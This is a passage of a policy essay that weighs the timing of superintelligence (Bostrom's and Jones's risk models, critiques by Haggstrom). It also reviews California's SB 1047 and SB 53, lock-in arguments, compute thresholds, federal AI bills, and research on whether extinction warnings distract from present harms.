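Ordinary productivity gains are small beside what some people expect from superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone will eventually die without it too, and that about 170,000 people die each day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. His paper is the most developed attempt to quantify the harm of delay, though he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

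People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. A person with that constant risk would live about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

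(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which simplifies to x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Never launching is a precaution that gives up 1,360 years of life per person (C) and removes the whole risk (e = 1) of losing 1,400 years (L), so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

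It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Bostrom treats 3% a year as a medium discount rate, the same rate that Wesseler and Zilberman applied to Golden Rice. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18. The limit then falls from 97%, the number people usually quote from the paper, to 44%, which is still a very high risk to accept.

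### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and suppose it falls at a steady rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). Expected years of life are highest after a wait of

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

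If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

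The longest waits are in the middle of the table. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. But one person in forty dies during that year and loses a 50% chance of a very long life, an average loss of about 1.25 points across the population, so waiting is worthwhile. After nearly nine years the risk is down to about 32%, and the loss from waiting another year would equal the gain.

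If researchers cut the risk by only 2% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point but brings a loss equivalent to 1.25 points. In the model, launching at once is then best, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. If they cut the risk by 90% a year, it falls to about 1% within two years, and waiting longer achieves little. An early launch is therefore best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves.

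Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait. Assuming a better life after launch shortens it, and so does giving extra weight to the worst-off people, who are more often old, sick or poor and have less to lose. If people value each extra year a little less than the one before, the wait becomes somewhat longer. In most cases, none of these changes produces a very long wait.

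Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months and slower progress after a year or so. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since in many of his scenarios people should even hurry to reach that stage.

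He also makes the launch decision depend on safety tests. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. People launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This resembles the staged relaxation of the gene-splicing rules, except that people could not reverse a mistaken launch.

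Bostrom's account implies that the 2023 letter called for a pause too early, when nobody had a system close to superintelligence. The 2026 bill also conflicts with his advice, because it would stop work before anyone could test the finished system and would ban superintelligence indefinitely.

### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming too high a death rate. A constant annual risk of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die each year. The true figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 1%, because most people alive today are not old. Short delays therefore do about a third of the harm that the model implies. With a more realistic death rate, someone who starts with a 20% risk and cuts it by a twentieth each year should wait several years rather than launch immediately.

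If the pause proposed in 2023 had delayed a friendly superintelligence by the full six months, about 31 million people, or 0.4% of the world, would have died in the meantime. On this basis, assuming a 20% risk, the pause would have been justified if it lowered the risk to 19.7% or less. That is a small reduction to achieve in six months. But Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress before such a system exists, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions may raise the risk.

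In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to the ethics of Bostrom's paper. The paper dismayed him, though he has long credited Bostrom as an influence on his thinking about AI. It leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and it measures existing people's welfare without asking what they want. Haggstrom suspects that most ordinary people, if offered a life of a thousand years, would refuse to accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

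Bostrom accounts for some of people's concern for others. He writes that an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, so these preferences roughly cancel. This argument covers living people's concern for each other but does not address Haggstrom's point about future generations.

Another critic restated the 97% risk as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain killing of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse, since in the second the surviving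 3% could have descendants.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. Both answers are reasonable, but in giving them he concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he told another reader online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Haggstrom calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study that view first and leave the impersonal one for later.

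Ageing may also be treatable without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify waiting much longer, because people would no longer be dying of old age while researchers worked on safety. He treats this as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely it is. Someone who expects such treatments within thirty years should estimate the harm from a pause at well below his figures.

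### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom had argued almost the opposite in 2003, from the impersonal view. He calculated that if people eventually settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even on conservative assumptions. But extinction would lose all of those future lives. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, and would lose only a tiny fraction of them, because galaxies last for billions of years. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

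At that exchange rate, a century-long pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one chance in ten million. The benefits lost to people alive today hardly matter in this comparison, which depends mainly on whether the pause lowers or raises the risk. A pause that raised it by one chance in ten million would do as much additional harm as another century of delay.

Even on this view, people should not wait forever, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Bostrom's 2026 paper summarises a model by Damon Binder that weighs this danger against that of an unsafe launch. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the model implies that people should keep waiting only as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1%.

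The 2003 and 2026 papers do not contradict each other. In 2003 Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about existing people would put more weight on speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit. The same pause can be well worth it or a terrible waste depending on whether future people count, and evidence about AI will not settle that question. Most people probably give future people some weight, but less than people alive today. Governments spend far more on today's citizens than on the distant future, but few voters would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life first.

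### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains. They should stop once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then outweighs another year of 10% growth. Jones assumed that they initially value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption.

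The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In one standard case (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's income adds the same amount of happiness however rich the person already is. In that case, people run the AI for 40 years, until they are about 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra money loses value somewhat faster, they stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and the choice between them alone changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about eight.

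Longer lives would justify accepting more risk from AI than higher incomes would. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's model tolerates a much higher total risk if AI can reduce mortality. A rich person gains little from another million dollars but still values another year of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, any risk below 50% would raise life expectancy, even if incomes did not change. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has a much stronger reason to accept the risk than someone who expects mainly cheaper goods.

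Jones's basic model assumes that the danger from AI never falls, so a pause cannot make AI safer, and that incomes do not grow without AI. The economist Tom Houlden later extended the model to relax both assumptions. Jones had also argued in 2016 that societies want more safety as they become richer, which can justify slower growth. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded from the same idea that faster growth might be safer if the most dangerous period is the one in which people can build terrible weapons but are not yet rich enough to protect themselves, because growth would get them through it sooner.

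### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, some of which resemble harms that have happened elsewhere. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing those who made them. People could react this way to the 2023 letter, even though it contained no dated prediction. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban, as Japan's temporary suspension nearly did.

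Other harms are specific to AI. Work might move to less careful countries or, if governments exempt national security, to the military. Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, so that when it ended, companies could suddenly train far more powerful systems than anyone had experience with. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require so much surveillance that it endangered freedom.

The harm a pause does depends on who pauses. A company that uses its lead to run extra tests does little harm, because the pause ends when its rivals catch up. Bostrom puts such leads at a few months, which is about how long Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A government moratorium can last longer and carries more of the dangers he lists. He thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a popular movement against AI than from officials' technical judgement. An international agreement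 that inspectors could verify could prevent cheating, but development could then not continue anywhere if the ban turned out to be a mistake. He is more hopeful about a short joint halt by the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest computing centres are idle.

Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier, but could build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control them. Companies would have a reason to fund safety research, because it would be the only way to get permission, and Congress would not have to repeal a ban if the research succeeded. Bostrom agrees that such a rule might in theory be better than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone can write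 the criteria precisely enough. If the authority set a standard of proof that no system could meet, the rule would be a ban in practice, as the Philippine court's demand for full scientific certainty was for Golden Rice.

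## California's SB 1047 and the charge of premature regulation

In 2024 California's legislature tried to write the kind of criteria that Bostrom doubts anyone can make precise. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes that no model had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a much weaker law, SB 53, exactly a year later. Opponents of SB 1047 complained that it came too early and would protect established companies. Enough has happened since to test both complaints.

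### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, if that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener's office said that a model this large would be substantially more powerful than any that existed.

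The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that did something criminal with little human supervision. Developers were not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

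Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, independent auditors would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

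If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training computation, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were.

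### The evidence of risk

Most of the evidence for the bill was expert opinion. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of an earlier version, quoted the 2023 pause letter, a statement by AI researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The committee's staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. They said the bill was about models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

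Wiener's office cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned that dangerous groups would get hold of AI. The survey is good evidence that researchers were worried, but it is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe was and no evidence about whether the danger starts at 10²⁶ calculations.

Anthropic came closer to offering a measurement. In a letter to Newsom that August, the company wrote that its work with experts in biodefence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years (Anthropic, 2024). The letter did not include the test results, so Newsom could not use it to check the trend.

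The bill was therefore a precaution, and to justify its cost, its supporters had to believe that the annual probability of harm was at least the break-even probability. Suppose the bill had cost five developers $10 million a year each (C = $50 million) and had removed a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1). The break-even probability would be 100% a year for the smallest harm it covered, $500 million, and 1% a year for a $50 billion catastrophe. On these illustrative figures, the bill made sense as protection against very large disasters but was hard to justify for the smallest harms it covered.

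### The arguments and the veto

Supporters said the bill mostly required what careful companies were already doing. According to the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, many leading developers already ran similar safety tests, and the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. Anthropic said that some companies had no safety plan and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

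Business groups disagreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The California Chamber of Commerce had found a real flaw in an earlier draft. The draft exempted developers from most duties if they showed that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but they had to show this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. Legislators removed the provision that summer.

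The bill's treatment of open-weight models was harder to fix. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it cheaply, and the June draft kept the original developer responsible until the retraining took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The committee's staff pointed out that a model's behaviour could start to change after about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of extra training. GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through retraining by strangers up to the draft's threshold. The final text required only "reasonable care", but developers would still have had to plan for what others might do to their models, a heavier burden for a company that published its weights than for one that sold access.

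Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also warned that one of the worst things for the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules. There is some sign that this happened. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute that skeptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the debate over this bill. Some were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars who thought the state was overstepping its authority on premises they did not share.

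In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Meanwhile, large models would face strict standards even when people used them for the most basic tasks. Answering the first objection would mean extending the rules to more developers, while answering the second would mean relaxing them for many uses. Both imply that rules should be based on evidence of what models can do. Newsom disagreed with those who saw no problem, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

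### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based his second bill, SB 53, on the report they published in June 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the bill's text, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists much of what Wiener gave up.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
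| Lighter duties for smaller firms | No | Yes, below $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, from large developers |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
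| Largest penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. It mostly requires companies to describe truthfully how they manage the risk of catastrophe. A company can comply with a poor safety plan as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The law therefore costs little and probably reduces risk only a little directly. Its main benefit is information that could help legislators judge whether stricter rules are needed.

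### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known version of the lock-in argument came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a year before the SB 1047 debate. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for an alliance between people who support a restriction on moral grounds and people who profit from it. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and criminals profited by selling illegal liquor. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who sincerely fear extinction as the Baptists. His bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, and he thought the bootleggers usually win.

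Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025), his firm's head of government affairs, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the law passed. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the closures alone do not show what the law did.

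Andreessen has interests of his own. His firm invests in start-ups that would bear new compliance costs, and he sits on the board of Meta, which gives away the weights of some of its models. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to give examples when asked which big companies he meant. None of this makes his argument wrong, but it should be judged by what the companies did.

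Most large companies did not support SB 1047, as they should have if they wanted it as protection from competition. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, and Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint. The trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice were among those asking for a veto, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Anthropic, then much smaller than Google or Meta, gave lukewarm approval. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newcomer, said California should probably pass the bill.

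This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Andreessen's argument predicts. A defender could reply that large companies want a regulator they can influence, and that they could not influence California's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models, which would have suited an established company. But if both supporting and opposing regulation count as signs of a plot, no company's behaviour could refute the theory.

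SB 53 fits the argument slightly better. Anthropic endorsed it and said it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, so the law requires almost nothing new of them. But newcomers with less than $500 million in revenue have fewer duties under it, and companies backing a law to hold back competitors would hardly have asked for that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Wiener had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill.

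### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

Regulation can protect large companies even if they never asked for it. The best measurements of this effect come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data to have a legal basis for it, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

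Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. By modelling the market with and without the law, they estimated that it cut the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run. The size of the effect is uncertain because the law covered so much of the store that few apps could serve as a comparison. The estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy.

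Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, although it persisted among advertising suppliers.

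These studies show that broad rules can drive out small firms and, at least for a while, favour large ones. They are weaker evidence against SB 1047, because GDPR applies even to a student with a free app, while SB 1047 would have covered only developers who could spend $100 million on training. If compliance had cost $5 million a year, it would have added 5% to the smallest budget the bill covered, and a company that can raise $100 million can probably raise $105 million. Seed regulation was more damaging because public institutes with small crops faced the same approval costs as Monsanto.

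The EU's AI Act is closer to GDPR. Besides the largest models, it regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and many of the companies that build tools for these uses are small. If the Act has a lock-in effect, it will probably appear in those markets first.

### Thresholds that went out of date

The charge of premature regulation has better support. In 2023 The Future Society proposed a threshold of 10²³ calculations, which the technology had already passed. A year later it supported SB 1047, whose threshold was a thousand times higher.

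Problems with SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations also soon appeared. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, less than five months after the veto. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that the model underlying R1 had taken roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newsom's warning about smaller models had come true within four months of the veto, at least for capability.

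The committee's staff had foreseen this. They wrote that models below the threshold might become dangerous and models above it might prove harmless, and they arranged for a state agency to revise the number every year from 2027. SB 53 also provides for a yearly review, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. Legislators gave up some flexibility to keep an agency from widening the law on its own.

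A compute threshold can be an easy way to decide which developers must look for danger, even if it doesn't measure danger itself. A badly placed threshold does little harm if those developers only have to publish a plan, as under SB 53. The stricter the duties, the more important it is to set the threshold correctly.

European legislators had similar difficulties on a larger scale. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was organised around uses and had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models during negotiations. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by the middle of 2025, before the duties for such models began to apply.

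Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early on unfinished requirements. The proposal shows that legislators can retreat from a premature rule, although by then the Act had been law for over a year.

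### Encryption rules that outlasted their repeal

American encryption controls, which skeptics cite as a precaution that officials eventually withdrew, left a lasting weakness in software. In the 1990s, American companies could export software only if its encryption was weak enough for intelligence agencies to break, so many built a deliberately weak mode into their web browsers and servers for foreign customers. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but programmers kept the weak mode so that newer software could still communicate with older software.

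In March 2015 researchers published a flaw, called FREAK, that let an attacker who could intercept internet traffic trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption mode. Anyone could then break the encryption in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable at the time. A second team described a related flaw, Logjam, two months later. Nobody has traced a major theft to either flaw, but millions of people had weaker protection for fifteen years after the rule's purpose had lapsed.

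Repealing a law does not remove what companies built to comply with it. SB 1047's shutdown requirement could have left behind switches that stop every copy of a widely used model, which would be attractive targets for hackers. The bill's drafters saw part of the problem and told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 53 would leave behind only documents, so a mistake in it would be much easier to undo.

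### The danger of waiting

Supporters of early rules reply that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The committee's staff quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly make regulation too late. The center argued that AI progresses faster than legislation, that nobody can predict a new model's abilities well, and that models spread quickly. In 2024 Anthropic described the same dilemma and proposed, as a compromise, starting with rules that require a safety process without prescribing its contents and adopting stricter ones in two or three years.

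Anthropic's forecast of serious misuse within one to three years has proved fairly accurate. Mythos Preview appeared about twenty months after the forecast, and the wave of cyber incidents in October 2026 came after twenty-six. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have helped. Anthropic withheld Mythos though no law required it to, and a Californian court would have had little power over the Chinese company that published GLM-5.3.

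The veto also left a one-year gap before SB 53. According to Legal Dive, Wiener said the veto meant that companies building a very powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Nobody appears to have traced a harm of the kind the bill defined to that year. In hindsight, the delay did little harm and led to a law with broader support, but Newsom could not have known this in 2024. If a catastrophe had been a year away, the delay would have looked like false reassurance.

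### Non-proliferation or resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan use the term non-proliferation for any policy that tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, and they prefer resilience. In 2025 they sorted resilience measures into four groups and argued that three would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include funding for risk research, whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents. The fourth group, which includes promoting open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

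Much of SB 53 consists of measures they approve of without reservation, which helps explain why it became law and SB 1047 did not. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can agree on requiring incident reports, which are useful either way. SB 1047's ban on releasing risky models was worthwhile only to someone who already took the risk seriously.

The dispute over stronger measures is partly about whether defenders can keep up. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained the most because they knew their own systems and could run the tools first. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and companies responded with better software and rewards for people who reported flaws, not with restrictions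 on computers.

Critics think this underrates chips as a physical bottleneck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI chips to the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, and argue that rival governments share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. The comparison works better for training than for use, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, which governments can try to track, while running a published model takes far fewer.

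Events in October 2026 supported both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in 2025 that better automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, but in autumn 2026 attackers gained at least a temporary advantage. The restriction on Mythos did not keep its abilities scarce for long, which fits their argument. A short restriction can still allow time for repairs like Project Glasswing's, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, but it achieves little if nobody uses the time.

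They also concede that resilience is hard to carry out. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few companies takes only one order from the executive. They admit that the federal government is not known for such work. A skeptic who opposes restrictions because resilience is better should therefore have to show that somebody is paying for it.

### The bills in Congress

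In 2024 OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that Congress should regulate AI instead. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* supported the bill and agreed that a federal law would be better, but did not expect one soon. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed one.

Members of Congress had, however, put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make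 developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Andreessen's charge that AI companies want a regulator for their own protection applies best to the MONITOR Act. Approval before release is a fixed cost, and a company that already has staff in Washington can get through the process more easily than a newcomer. Officials might also hesitate to refuse a model that many businesses depend on. The charge applies less well to the SAFE AI Act, because liability and limits on growth would fall hardest on the companies with the most capable models. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, so none would give the companies the single federal rulebook that many have asked for.

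It is harder to tell whether these proposals are premature than it was with SB 1047. Legislators in 2024 were writing rules for models that did not exist, whereas those in 2026 can point to the insurance claims filed and the websites shut down by governments after Mythos. These events are evidence of danger from hacking, but not direct evidence of the loss of control that limits on capability growth are meant to prevent.

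Delay is a problem even for a well-founded rule. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, while open-weight models matched Mythos's skill at building exploits in about five months. By the time the regulator opened, anyone could have spent more than a year running models with the skill that prompted the law.

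## Extinction warnings and attention to present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, hundreds of AI scientists and a sitting member of Congress. The statement imposed no rules, so it did not delay any benefits or protect any company. Critics objected that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

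In June, the Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued in response that doomsday talk encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, saw the talk as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers of Scientific American to look at the harm AI does now. Such critics point to biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs, faked images and the energy AI consumes.

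Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university as Bender, described in Undark how the diversion might work. Repairing today's harms, he argued, takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike, while warning about a distant catastrophe costs a company very little. He wrote that people can attend to both in theory, but in practice "money and attention are finite", and he noted that the signatories themselves had used the word "priority".

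Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply to the Nature editorial, uses the same reasoning as the break-even formula. But that reasoning does not fully answer Calo, because legislators with limited time still have to decide how to spend it.

Whether extinction warnings have drawn attention away from present harms is an empirical question. The warnings might make the public care less about those harms, push them out of the news, take money from the people who study them, or turn legislators towards systems that do not exist yet. Any of these effects could occur without the others.

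### What readers of extinction headlines worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups.

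Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower belief that AI could cause immediate harms. That belief rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. In the third experiment, which measured everything together, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

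One result fits the critics' claim. In the May experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, and its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points. If extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms, the effect is probably small.

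The experiments cannot show the effects of years of such headlines. Their rating scales also let people express concern about every risk at once, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories fit on the front page. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how funding, expertise and institutional agendas are affected.

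Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. On this evidence, extinction warnings competed only weakly for the public's concern, at least until the autumn of 2025.

### Searches, grants and research papers

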